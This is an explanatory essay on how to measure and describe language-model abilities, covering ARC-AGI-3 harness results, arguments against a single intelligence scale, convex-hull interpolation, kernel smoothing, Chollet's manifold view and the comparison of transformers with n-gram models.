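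The best model scored 0.50% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same "Standard harness". A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can look back at. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a different harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

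In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Someone who cited ARC-AGI-3 in the spring as proof that models can't learn the way people do would have had to withdraw the claim by the autumn.

Scores have risen since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results from 4 December, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the best under the Standard harness, with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under that harness and 100% under the one that preserves its reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon therefore shrinks from 20.5 points under the Standard harness to 2.5 under the other.

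Which harness gives the fairer comparison with people is debatable. The harness supplies no solutions and only lets the model reuse its own reasoning, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the software too much credit. The human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so preserving the model's reasoning arguably puts it on more equal terms with them. ARC Prize holds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage with the Standard harness. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and on a long project it is probably part of being competent.

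OpenAI had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score tripled when two settings let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. With those settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with the official test conditions, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

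A school level covers much more than these games do. The players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so each game tests what someone can learn in about ten minutes. Each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and does not claim that Astra has achieved AGI.

### The case against a single scale

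The newest language models can navigate an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people but can't get a sock into a simulated washing machine, so it isn't clear where they belong on a scale from toddler to professor. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no such scale. They reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. In discussions of AI, this ranking usually runs from "narrow AI", which does one kind of task, through human-level AGI to superintelligence. Forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" also depend on the assumption, because they require a single quantity that grows.

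They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who criticised this sequence in "The Global Brain Argument". Schneider calls chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people in some respects and fall short in others. To match a normal person on ordinary tasks, a chatbot would have to improve at some things and get worse at others. Developers have no reason to make it worse, so AI may never pass through a humanlike stage. Schneider warns that people waiting for that stage as a sign that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

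One could accept all this and keep the single scale. Hikers can climb a mountain by different paths, and all of them still pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reply is that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, so a single score requires someone to divide them into types and decide how much each type counts. In the simplest case the score is

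G = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n,

where s_i is how well the system does on tasks of type i, and the weights w_i add up to 1.

For example, suppose a model scores 95 at mathematics and 5 at housework, and a high school student scores 40 and 90. With equal weights, the student is ahead by 65 to 50. If mathematics counts for 80%, the model is ahead by 77 to 50. The model overtakes the student when mathematics counts for more than about 61%, and no fact about either of them determines whether the right weight is higher or lower than that. A more complicated formula could let one severe weakness pull the whole score down, but someone would have to choose by how much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any such formula, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

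They argue that using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because it favours whatever humans happen to be good at. We learn languages easily but have a very small working memory and do arithmetic slowly. They also point out that apes presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling".

The argument is weaker when abilities correlate, because most choices of weights then give a similar ranking. Human test scores correlate well enough to yield a general factor, and so do language models' benchmark scores, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several fairly separate abilities. A single scale can therefore be reasonably informative for comparing people with each other or models with each other, but it is much less informative for comparing a model with a person, because they have different strengths.

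Weights also need not be arbitrary when the comparison has a purpose. For example, a hospital that wants help with its records can weight tasks by how much time its staff spend on them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow this by treating general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. They rule out a ranking that holds for every purpose, which is how people usually understand "smarter than a high schooler".

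### Tests for a strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" and expect it to make mistakes that few people would make. They discuss adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people don't notice, but an image-recognition program mislabels them. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from such errors that the programs had not learned the underlying concepts. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues later showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. People also make systematic mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

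Performance on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about a system's general intelligence, whether it is a bizarre failure on the kiwi problem, a high score on an IQ test, or a proof of a famous conjecture. A tester would have to sample many kinds of goals and environments, including some that people would not think to try because they find them trivial.

A defender could dismiss any mistake as strange, just as they could blame any failure on "auxiliary" demands, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition limits this defense. Each kind of goal that a system can't achieve narrows its range, so enough failures of different kinds show that it is less general. A single blind spot can also matter a great deal in practice. A robot that can't do the dishes doesn't help someone who needs them done, even if its failure is compatible with outstanding general intelligence.

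### What one scale can still convey

Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman give different school levels, but all rank later models above earlier ones. A listener who knows nothing about language models learns from any of the three, correctly, that the models improved a lot in a few years. Commenters under the forum post similarly defend single-scale graphs as a useful way to teach people that AI may soon pass human ability. But a listener may also infer from a school level how large each improvement was and what else the model can do, and school levels are an unreliable guide to both.

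Another commenter agreed that a single scale describes present models badly but expected it to work again soon. The commenter predicted that AI would go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and thought a single scale was accurate enough for a change that fast. The weighting formula supports part of this view, because a model that did better than a person on every type of task would get the higher score whatever the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours.

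"Almost everything" leaves room for exceptions, and how much they matter depends on the weight given to each type of task. Suppose a model scores 95 on each of nine types of task and 5 on a tenth, while a person scores 60 on each of the nine and 90 on the tenth. The person comes out ahead only if the tenth type gets more than about 29% of the total weight. If the tenth type is physical work, someone who wants a robot for housework might well give it that much weight, but someone who wants help with a proof would not.

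## Interpolation and extrapolation

"Interpolation" compares a language model's output with its training data, whereas IQ scores and school levels compare the model with people. The word has at least five senses in this debate.

Estimating the temperature at one o'clock from readings at noon and two o'clock is interpolation. Estimating it at six o'clock from the same readings is extrapolation, which is riskier. The geometric sense extends this to any number of measurements. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of its training data, the smallest convex region that contains the data. For dots on paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Statisticians also say that a model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly, whatever it does with new inputs. François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI puzzles, uses the word for moving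 along a curved surface that a network has learned from its data. The economist DeLong, who calls language models kernel smoothers, uses it for working out a text's continuation from the continuations of similar texts. In casual use, "it only interpolates" often means that a model never produces anything new.

Exact fitting is the easiest sense to separate from the others, because it concerns only examples the model has already seen. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes an experiment that shuffles the labels in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 4 may carry the label 7. A network can still learn to reproduce the shuffled labels, but it gets no better at labelling new images. So an exact fit doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything useful, but it doesn't rule that out either. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Interpolation in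 Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) discusses networks that could memorise all their training data and still do well on new data, which he at first found "very weird, even disturbing".

Language models don't interpolate in this sense, because different documents continue the same opening words in different ways, and no model can give each of those continuations a probability of 1.

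### Why new points fall outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that neural networks almost never interpolate in the geometric sense. A new point x lies in the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where every λ_i ≥ 0 and the λ_i add up to 1.

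Ruis illustrates this in a blog post, also called *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, with four training points at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is in the hull because it is the average of all four corners. The point (2.5, 2) is outside it, because no average of numbers up to 2 can be 2.5.

When each data point is a single measurement, a new point usually falls within the range of the old ones. If 99 random points lie on a line and one more is added from the same source, the new point is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. Only two of those places are at the ends, so it falls between the old extremes 98% of the time. If every point has 100 independent coordinates, the probability that the new point falls within the old range on all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

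Even 13% is too high, because the ranges form a box and the hull is smaller than that box, just as a rubber band around scattered dots cuts off the corners of a rectangle drawn around them. In this example the hull has no volume, so a random new point has no chance of landing exactly on it. Two points on a sheet of paper give only a line segment, three points in a room give only a flat triangle, and 99 points in 100 dimensions give a figure with at most 98 dimensions.

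This result depends on the coordinates being independent. If all 100 were copies of one number, the probability would go back up to 98%. Real data are somewhere in between, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar colours.

More data makes the hull bigger, so how much would be enough? Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem about N training points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull tends to 0 if N is below

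N = 2^(d/2) / d,

and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 100 this is about 11 trillion points. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and for d = 784 it is about 10¹¹⁵.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it describes the limit as d grows and gives no probability for any particular d. For d = 10, the formula gives about three points, but a hull in ten dimensions needs at least eleven points to have any volume.

The half of the theorem about large N also appears to be misquoted. The original result, from 1988, concerns whether all N points are corners of their own hull, with none inside it. Below the threshold they almost certainly are, so a new point is almost certainly outside as well. Above the threshold some point probably lies inside, but this doesn't mean most new points do. In a ball with 100 dimensions, about 87% of points are more than 98% of the way from the centre to the surface. A flat cut through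 such a point, at right angles to the line from the centre, slices off less than one part in 10⁷⁰ of the ball. If no training point is in that slice, the new point is outside the hull, so 11 trillion training points would be far too few. Ruis's account of the paper's simulations, which used bell-curve data, fits this too. In seven dimensions a new point has an even chance of being in the hull with about 250 training points, whereas the formula gives fewer than two. The mistake understates the paper's case, since interpolation is even rarer than the quoted theorem implies.

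### The tests on images

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from three standard collections: MNIST, CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs, each with about 150,000 numbers). They kept only some of each image's pixel values, taken either from its centre or from a blurred and shrunken copy, and measured the share of test images that lay in the hull of the training images. This share fell exponentially as they kept more values, and became negligible with far fewer values than a full image contains. They tried at most 147 values, which is less than 1% of an ImageNet photograph.

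One possible objection is that interpolation happens in a network's embeddings rather than in pixels. An image-recognition network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which images of similar things tend to end up close together. To test this, the team took ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, and randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers in its embedding. For comparison, they also used a random projection, which mixes the pixel values with random weights and involves no learning.

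| Test images inside the hull | Trained network, 10 numbers | Trained network, 20 numbers | Trained network, 30 numbers | Random projection, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% | 0% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% | 22% |

With 10 of the 512 numbers, nearly all the test images are inside. With 30, hardly any are, except in MNIST, where the share was 14%, give or take 12 points between random selections. Using all 512 numbers could not raise these shares, because if an image is a weighted average of training images on the full list, the same weights also work for any part of the list.

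On ImageNet, 22% of test images are inside the hull after a random projection, but only 1% are after processing by the trained network. Yet it is the trained network's embedding that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of trucks. Having more test images inside the hull therefore doesn't mean that a representation is more useful.

The team also studied artificial data that lay on a single curve winding through many dimensions. Although one number gives a position on the curve, the amount of data needed to keep new points in the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. Extra dimensions left that amount unchanged only when the data lay in a flat subspace, like dots on a sheet of paper in a room.

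Pictures of such data can be misleading. Every corner of an eight-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but when the team used eight standard methods to draw the corners in two dimensions, many appeared to lie among the others. This supports critics who say that drawings mislead, but it doesn't show that people's ideas about interpolation come from drawings.

### What it means to be outside

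Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate. They add that, since some of these models outperform people, there is no reason to avoid extrapolation, and it doesn't indicate how well a model generalises.

Whether a point is in the hull depends only on the training data and the point, not on the model, so extrapolation in this sense doesn't show that neural networks go far beyond their data. Suppose a program stores every MNIST training image and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored one. This is about as close to pure memory as a classifier can get. Yet nearly every test image is outside the hull of the stored images, so the program "extrapolates" as much as any neural network does.

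The hull also can't separate easy inputs from hard ones if almost all of them are outside it. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) found that all the test images they examined were outside the hull, even in an embedding with only 64 numbers. But the distances were modest. For CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR with ten kinds of object, they ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. X-rays and handwritten digits are also outside this hull, and nobody expects a network trained on CIFAR-10 to recognise them. Yousefzadeh and Mollick therefore propose using the term extrapolation only within the scope of the training set, which requires another way to decide what is in scope.

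They also moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull and gave the result to a trained network. The network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%, so it relies on details that no blend of training images can reproduce. However, the moved images looked vague, and people would struggle to classify most of them too. The drop also doesn't show that the lost details are very unlike anything in the training data.

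The argument refutes some researchers' explanation that networks succeed because new inputs fall within the convex hull of their training data. Balestriero and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and ask for new geometric definitions that match how well models generalise. The argument does not refute the claim that language models interpolate in some other sense.

### Text has no obvious hull

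All of these experiments used images. Pixel values are measurements, so averaging two of them gives a sensible value in between, but averaging two token numbers does not. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the tokenizer gave "un" the number 359 and "h" the number 71. The average is 215, which is the number of an unrelated token.

A common way around this is to give every possible token its own coordinate at each position in the text, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for all the others. An average of different texts then contains fractions wherever they differ, so it is never itself a text. Every text that isn't an exact copy of a training text is therefore outside the hull, and a language model counts as extrapolating even when it reads a famous quotation with one letter wrong.

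Another way is to record only how often each word occurs. Some new texts would then fall inside the hull, but "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same point. One could also use the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, but the hull would then differ between models and between layers of the same model. These lists usually contain thousands of numbers, so the result would presumably resemble the one for images. Without a reason to prefer one representation, there is no single answer to whether a text lies inside the hull.

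### Averaging similar texts

DeLong, whose view doesn't depend on a convex hull, describes a language model as a very flexible function from strings of words to their continuations. He starts from the claim that a string of twenty words that isn't a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate has less than a 0.1% chance of ever having been written before. The function can return the known continuation for a prompt that is in the training data, but it has to "interpolate, somehow" for any other prompt.

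Kernel smoothing is a definite way to do this. The estimate for a new input x is

ŷ(x) = Σ K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ K(x, x_i),

where y_i is the known value for example x_i, and the kernel K is large when x and x_i are similar. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values*, the positions 2 and 5 have the values 10 and 20, and we want a value for position 4. The squared distances are 4 and 1, so K is e⁻⁴ for one and e⁻¹ for the other. After division by their sum, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the estimate is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 20, or about 19.5.

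The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest known values. At position 9, the estimate is almost exactly 20, even if the real values keep rising. This is a serious limit when estimating a single number, but less so when generating text. A smoother for language would average the probabilities of the next token, so it could never produce a token that followed none of its examples. It could still produce a new page, because a long series of tokens that each followed some example can form a text that nobody has written.

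How good the estimate is depends on K. "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" are close if K reflects meaning, but have nothing in common if K counts shared words. If K can be any function, the description excludes very little. For example, a smoother for addition could use a kernel of 1 for stored sums that have the same answer as the new one and 0 for the rest. It would always be right as long as a stored sum had that answer, but only because computing K requires doing the addition. Calling a model a kernel smoother is therefore informative only if the kernel is also specified. DeLong seems aware of this, since he writes that the "Deep Magic" of language models is in the interpolation process and the shape of the training data.

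Language models also contain real kernel smoothing, in a component called attention that combines information from different tokens in the context. *Dive into Deep Learning* presents attention as a descendant of kernel smoothing, and the arithmetic is the same as in the example above. But attention averages over the tokens in the current context, whereas DeLong's description suggests an average over the training examples, which a model no longer has when people use it. A model also applies attention many times, with other calculations in between, and the result need not be an average of anything simple. So the presence of kernel smoothing in parts of a model doesn't establish that the whole model is a kernel smoother.

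The name "attention" can also mislead. In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Shalizi calls for reviving Drew McDermott's critique of "wishful mnemonics", which name part of a program after the ability its makers hope it has. The same weighted average can be called "attention", which makes people think of a mind, or "kernel smoothing", which makes them think of a spreadsheet.

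DeLong supports his view with an example from April 2025, when he asked ChatGPT for the archive.org address of a particular edition of Machiavelli's *The Prince* and got a wrong answer. Smoothing would explain this well, since a blend of real addresses looks like an address but leads nowhere. However, a person who half remembered the address might make the same kind of mistake, so one wrong answer is weak evidence about the procedure that produced it. In *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs*, DeLong (2025) grants that modern advanced machine-learning models (MAMLMs) are capable at complex information processing but still denies that they are brains.

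### Chollet's learned surface

Chollet comes closest to explaining why interpolation works. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, and almost all of them look like noise. *Deep Learning with Python* explains that the few that look like digits are connected. One handwritten digit can be gradually changed into another, and nearly every image along the way still looks like a digit. Mathematicians call such a connected, smoothly curved region a manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as faces, voices and language lie on manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. A network that has learned the shape of the manifold can handle a new input by relating it to others nearby.

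Interpolating along the manifold differs from averaging the inputs. A point halfway between two digits on the manifold is usually a digit, whereas the average of their pixels is usually a smear. The evidence about convex hulls therefore doesn't count against Chollet.

For example, suppose the training data are 360 points on a circle, one degree apart, and the new point is on the circle at 10.5 degrees. It is outside the hull, because every point on a circle is outside the hull of the others. But it is outside by only 0.004% of the radius, and it lies between two close neighbours. Now suppose all the training points are on the upper half of the circle and the new point is at the bottom. This point is also outside the hull, but it is far from any training point. Distance along the circle distinguishes the easy case from the hard one, but being outside the hull does not.

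Chollet holds that interpolation along a manifold gives only local generalisation, the ability to deal with things very close to what the model has seen. He argues that people cope with new situations every day because they can reason and abstract. In *Deep Learning with Python* he describes language models as databases that can interpolate between their entries. In this account, a prompt such as "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate" retrieves a stored piece of knowledge and a stored way of changing style. He writes that whether a model can solve a problem has "everything to do with familiarity" and nothing to do with the problem's complexity.

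He gives several examples. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because a trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common online. Language models also did well on a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, but only with the numbers that usually appear online. They often failed with other numbers. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. They added multi-digit numbers correctly only about 70% of the time, and did better with common digits.

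Addition is a good test of the theory because similar questions can have answers with quite different digits. For example, 4357 + 8942 is 13299, and 4357 + 8943 is 13300. Raising one digit of the question by one changes three digits of the answer, so a model that blends the answers to similar questions will often get some digits wrong.

The main weakness of Chollet's account is that nobody can specify the manifold of human language. One can always explain a model's success by saying that the problem was close to something in its training data, and its failure by saying that the problem was far away. Used this way, the theory fits any result. To test it, researchers need a way to measure how close a problem is to the training data before they see the model's answer.

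Chollet himself limits what the theory covers. In February 2024 he wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation", a remark Willison (2024) posted on his blog. In December, Willison quoted him again: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." OpenAI's o3 had just scored 76% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, or 88% with far more computation. Base models had improved only from 0% to about 10% while growing roughly 50,000-fold. Chollet attributes the difference to o3 adapting during the test by searching through possible lines of reasoning. He saw signs of "genuine fluid intelligence" in it, but objected that its best score had cost more than $20,000 per puzzle and that it still failed puzzles that people find easy.

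So Chollet's claim about interpolation applies mainly to a fixed network that answers immediately. Many models now write out long reasoning first, and anyone who cites him for the view that these models only interpolate leaves out much of what he thinks.

Each step of the reasoning may still be interpolation, but a series of familiar steps can solve an unfamiliar problem. To add two numbers on paper, one needs to know what to write for each pair of digits, with or without a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Someone who has memorised those cases and works column by column can add any of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and longer ones too, including sums unlike any they have seen, provided they don't lose their place.

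### Testing whether models produce anything new

Strange Loop Canon's 2024 essay made the casual claim that a model "only interpolates". This claim is vaguer than the technical ones, but it can be tested once someone defines what would count as something new.

One approach is to test questions that are progressively less like the training data but no harder. If a model depends on familiarity, its accuracy should drop. The Alice riddle is suitable because its rule stays the same for any numbers. With 17 brothers and 46 sisters the answer is 47, and a person who solved the usual version would hardly find this one harder. If a model gets only the usual version right, unfamiliarity is the obvious explanation. Chollet's results with the riddle support that explanation, but researchers would have to repeat the test on current models, with many different numbers and several attempts at each.

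Existing studies have used rougher measures of distance. One used the dates of coding problems as a sign of whether GPT-4 could have seen them, and found that it solved ten old problems and none of the newer ones. When Reddy M and Karmakar reworded exam questions, average accuracy fell by seven points, to 54.5%, on the least direct version. This suggests that familiar wording helps, but if the models had only been matching wording, their accuracy should have fallen much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. The result shows that models can go beyond the phrasing of what they have read. It doesn't show whether they can go beyond the content, because the reworded questions still asked about the same facts.

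A decline with distance from familiar examples also isn't unique to machines. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite 2020 work by Webb and colleagues in which neural networks did worse at visual analogies the further the test was from the training data. They also cite experiments in which people were less confident when extrapolating than when interpolating. To show that models handle distance worse than people do, a study would need to compare how steeply their performance declines on the same questions. Even then, a model might fail on an unusual problem about space, for example, because it had seen too little about space in general, which more data could fix.

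Researchers can also test a model on new combinations of familiar skills. Suppose a model has learned 100 separate skills, such as sorting a list, writing in rhyme or converting units. There are 4,950 ways to combine two of them, 161,700 ways to combine three and about 3.9 million ways to combine four. If researchers control the training data, they can leave out certain combinations and then test the model on those. A model that succeeds can't be recalling an example of the combination, because the training data didn't include one. Outsiders don't know what data a commercial model was trained on, so they can only choose combinations that are unlikely to appear there.

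People disagree about whether such a success would count as something new. Chollet's request for a Python answer in the style of a pirate is a combination of this kind, and he treats it as retrieval from a database. But his kaleidoscope hypothesis is that everything we experience recombines a fairly small number of basic elements, and that intelligence consists in extracting these elements and recombining them for a new situation. If that is right, people don't do anything beyond recombination either. The disagreement is then about whether a model can combine the parts in the way a new problem requires, or can only apply ways of combining them that it learned in training. Results on ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, suggest that the best systems of late 2026 can do at least some of the former.

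Unsolved problems in mathematics seem to be the clearest test, since a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. If GPT-5.6 Sol's reported proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is correct and no earlier proof exists, it refutes the claim that language models can only repeat results from their training data, however many other problems the model fails to solve.

A single success doesn't show how often AI succeeds, and companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. A fixed set of problems gives a better measure of the success rate. Epoch AI's Erdős problem set, from September 2026, consists of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of the 68 problems, or about 3%.

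That number is hard to interpret in either direction. Mathematicians had not solved these problems, so a model with a low score could still be quite good at solving new problems, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions. It would help to know how many of the 68 a good mathematician could solve with comparable time and money, though it might well be none.

The two solutions may also be less novel than they sound. Some problems stay open because few people have tried them, and a standard method may be enough to solve them. A proof may already exist in an old paper under a different name, and the model could have read it. Even a new proof may consist entirely of known techniques, as many proofs by human mathematicians do. Specialists could provide better evidence of novelty by searching the literature for earlier versions of each proof and identifying which steps, if any, they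 had not seen before.

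## N-gram models and what language models add to them

The n-gram comparison is easier to test than the claim that language models interpolate, because anyone can build an n-gram model and run it beside a language model. People who make the comparison may mean that the two do the same task, make similar predictions, or work the same way.

### Predicting by counting

An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. If c stands for those tokens and w for a possible next token, the model gives w the probability

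P(w | c) = count(c w) / count(c),

where count(c w) is the number of times w follows c in the training text, and count(c) is the number of times any token follows c.

For example, suppose the training text consists of these four sentences and every word is one token:

- the cat sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the sofa
- the dog sat on the mat
- a dog slept on the sofa

A 4-gram model predicts the next word from the previous three. "Sat on the" occurs three times in the training text, twice before "mat" and once before "sofa", so the model gives "mat" a probability of 2/3 and "sofa" 1/3.

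Now suppose the new text is "the cat lay on the". "Lay on the" never occurs in the four sentences, so the formula gives 0/0. A common remedy is back-off, in which the program drops the earliest word and tries again with "on the". This shorter context occurs four times, twice before "mat" and twice before "sofa", so each gets a probability of 1/2. If "on the" had been missing too, the program would have tried "the" and, failing that, used each word's overall frequency.

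The model also gives zero probability to any word that never follows a given context in the training text, such as "rug" after "sat on the". If someone does write "sat on the rug", the cross-entropy penalty is −log 0, which is infinite. Engineers therefore take a little probability from the continuations they have counted and share it among the others. This technique is called smoothing, but it is different from the kernel smoothing in DeLong's description.

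Even this tiny model can produce a sentence that isn't in its training text. Every run of four words in "the dog sat on the sofa" occurs somewhere in the four sentences, but the whole sentence does not.

The back-off example shows the n-gram program's main weakness. A person might guess "sofa", because lying down is more like sleeping than like sitting, and the only sleeper in the four sentences is on the sofa. The program can't make this connection because it treats "lay", "slept" and "sat" as three unrelated words.

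### Most contexts never occur

A longer context usually allows a better prediction if the training text contains that context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible contexts of four tokens. A training text of ten trillion tokens can contain at most ten trillion of them, or about one in 625,000.

That figure exaggerates the difficulty, since most of the possible contexts are gibberish. But ordinary writing also soon contains sequences that were never counted. If DeLong is right that a string of twenty words is almost always new, a program that required a twenty-word match could not make a prediction for most sentences. Engineers who build n-gram models therefore have to keep n small or often back off to shorter contexts, while a language model can use thousands of tokens at once.

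### What speaks for the comparison

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". Developers train them to predict the nth token from the n − 1 tokens before it, so he describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as "a roughly 3001-gram model of language".

He thinks language models do "approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a continuation one word at a time, so it may combine pieces of different texts and isn't guaranteed to reproduce any of them. He says this explains both why the models seem creative and why they make things up.

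To test this, his research group gave language models planning problems, including some from Blocks World, where the planner must find a sequence of moves that puts blocks into the required stacks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems. The researchers then changed the names of the actions and objects. Standard planning programs have no trouble with this, since the problem stays the same, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. Kambhampati compares its earlier successes to a job candidate's good answer to "Why are manhole covers round?", which once showed analytical skill and now mostly shows that the candidate has studied interview questions.

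In an earlier column for Communications of the ACM, he also warned about people who keep prompting a model until its answer is right. Because they know the right answer, they can unintentionally steer the model to it when it might not have produced that answer without help. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

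These experiments are too old to show how well current models plan. They suggest that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar names, but they don't show that it worked like an n-gram model. The text describing each new arrangement of blocks is probably not in the training data, so a program that only counted exact sequences would presumably have done very badly even with the original names. The words "on steroids" don't explain what accounts for the other 30%.

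The comparison also has mathematical support. Most language models are transformers, which are networks built from layers of attention and other arithmetic. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weighted average over the tokens in the context. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved that for every n-gram model, there is a transformer that gives every possible text exactly the same probability as that model does. For example, a transformer can copy a 4-gram model by using three heads, each picking out one of the previous three tokens. The rest of the network then turns those tokens into the probabilities in the 4-gram model's table.

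Svete and Cotterell describe this result as a lower bound, meaning that transformers can represent at least this much and possibly more. It doesn't show that training produces a transformer arranged in this way. The proof applies only to attention that can give some tokens no weight. Practical models use soft attention, which gives every earlier token some weight, and the researchers left that case for later because it is harder to analyse.

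### Counting inside the prompt

Some transformers do learn to count sequences in the prompt. For *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues invented thousands of small artificial languages. Each came from a randomly generated machine with 4 to 12 states, which produces a symbol whenever it moves from one state to another. Each problem contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the network had to predict each next symbol. None of the test languages appeared in training, so the network had to work out their patterns from the strings in the prompt.

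Transformers did this better than the other kinds of network in the study, and their predictions closely matched those of smoothed n-gram models that used only the strings in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues also found evidence that some attention heads, which they call "n-gram heads", specialise in computing n-gram statistics. Building such heads into transformers with 340 million parameters, trained on ordinary text, lowered perplexity by up to 6.7%, from about 17 to about 16. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is.

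For example, in a story about an invented character named Quillon Tarn, a head of this kind can find the earlier "Quillon" when the word appears again and raise the probability of "Tarn".

An n-gram model that counted its training text in advance could not do this, because the name was never in that text. The finding supports the comparison in that counting what follows what is part of how these transformers predict. It also weakens the comparison, because the transformers have learned a procedure for counting and can apply it to a language that was not in their training text, whereas an ordinary n-gram model has only the counts it has already made.

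### A very large Markov chain

"3001-gram model" can also be a purely mathematical claim. If a language model's weights are fixed and its context holds at most L tokens, then

P(next token | all earlier tokens) = P(next token | last L tokens).

Svete and Cotterell call this the n-gram assumption, here with n = L + 1. It makes the model a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The state is the text in the context. Each step adds a token at the end and, once the context is full, drops the oldest.

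This is correct. For example, a model with a context of 3,000 tokens can't use the beginning of a long novel by the time it reaches the end, unless the surrounding software has saved notes or can look up the passage.

But the same equation holds for any program that computes probabilities from a limited amount of text. For example, a program could read two numbers of up to 20 digits, add them and give the correct sum a probability of 1. Its output would depend only on the last 40 or so characters, so in principle one could list its output for every input in a table. One can't tell from the table's existence whether the program adds the numbers or looks up the answer.

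A language model cannot simply look up its probabilities in a table, because the table would be too large. With 50,000 possible tokens and a context of 3,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁰⁹⁷ full contexts, and each needs its own list of 50,000 probabilities. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. A network of anything like that size has to use the same methods to compute probabilities for a vast number of contexts.

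Counting could not fill in the table either. Almost every prompt of 3,000 tokens is new, so a 3001-gram model built from counts would nearly always have to back off to the last few tokens, and it would predict about as well as a model with a much smaller n. GPT-3.5 and the count-based model would both be Markov chains with the same number of states, but a user would notice the difference within a sentence or two.

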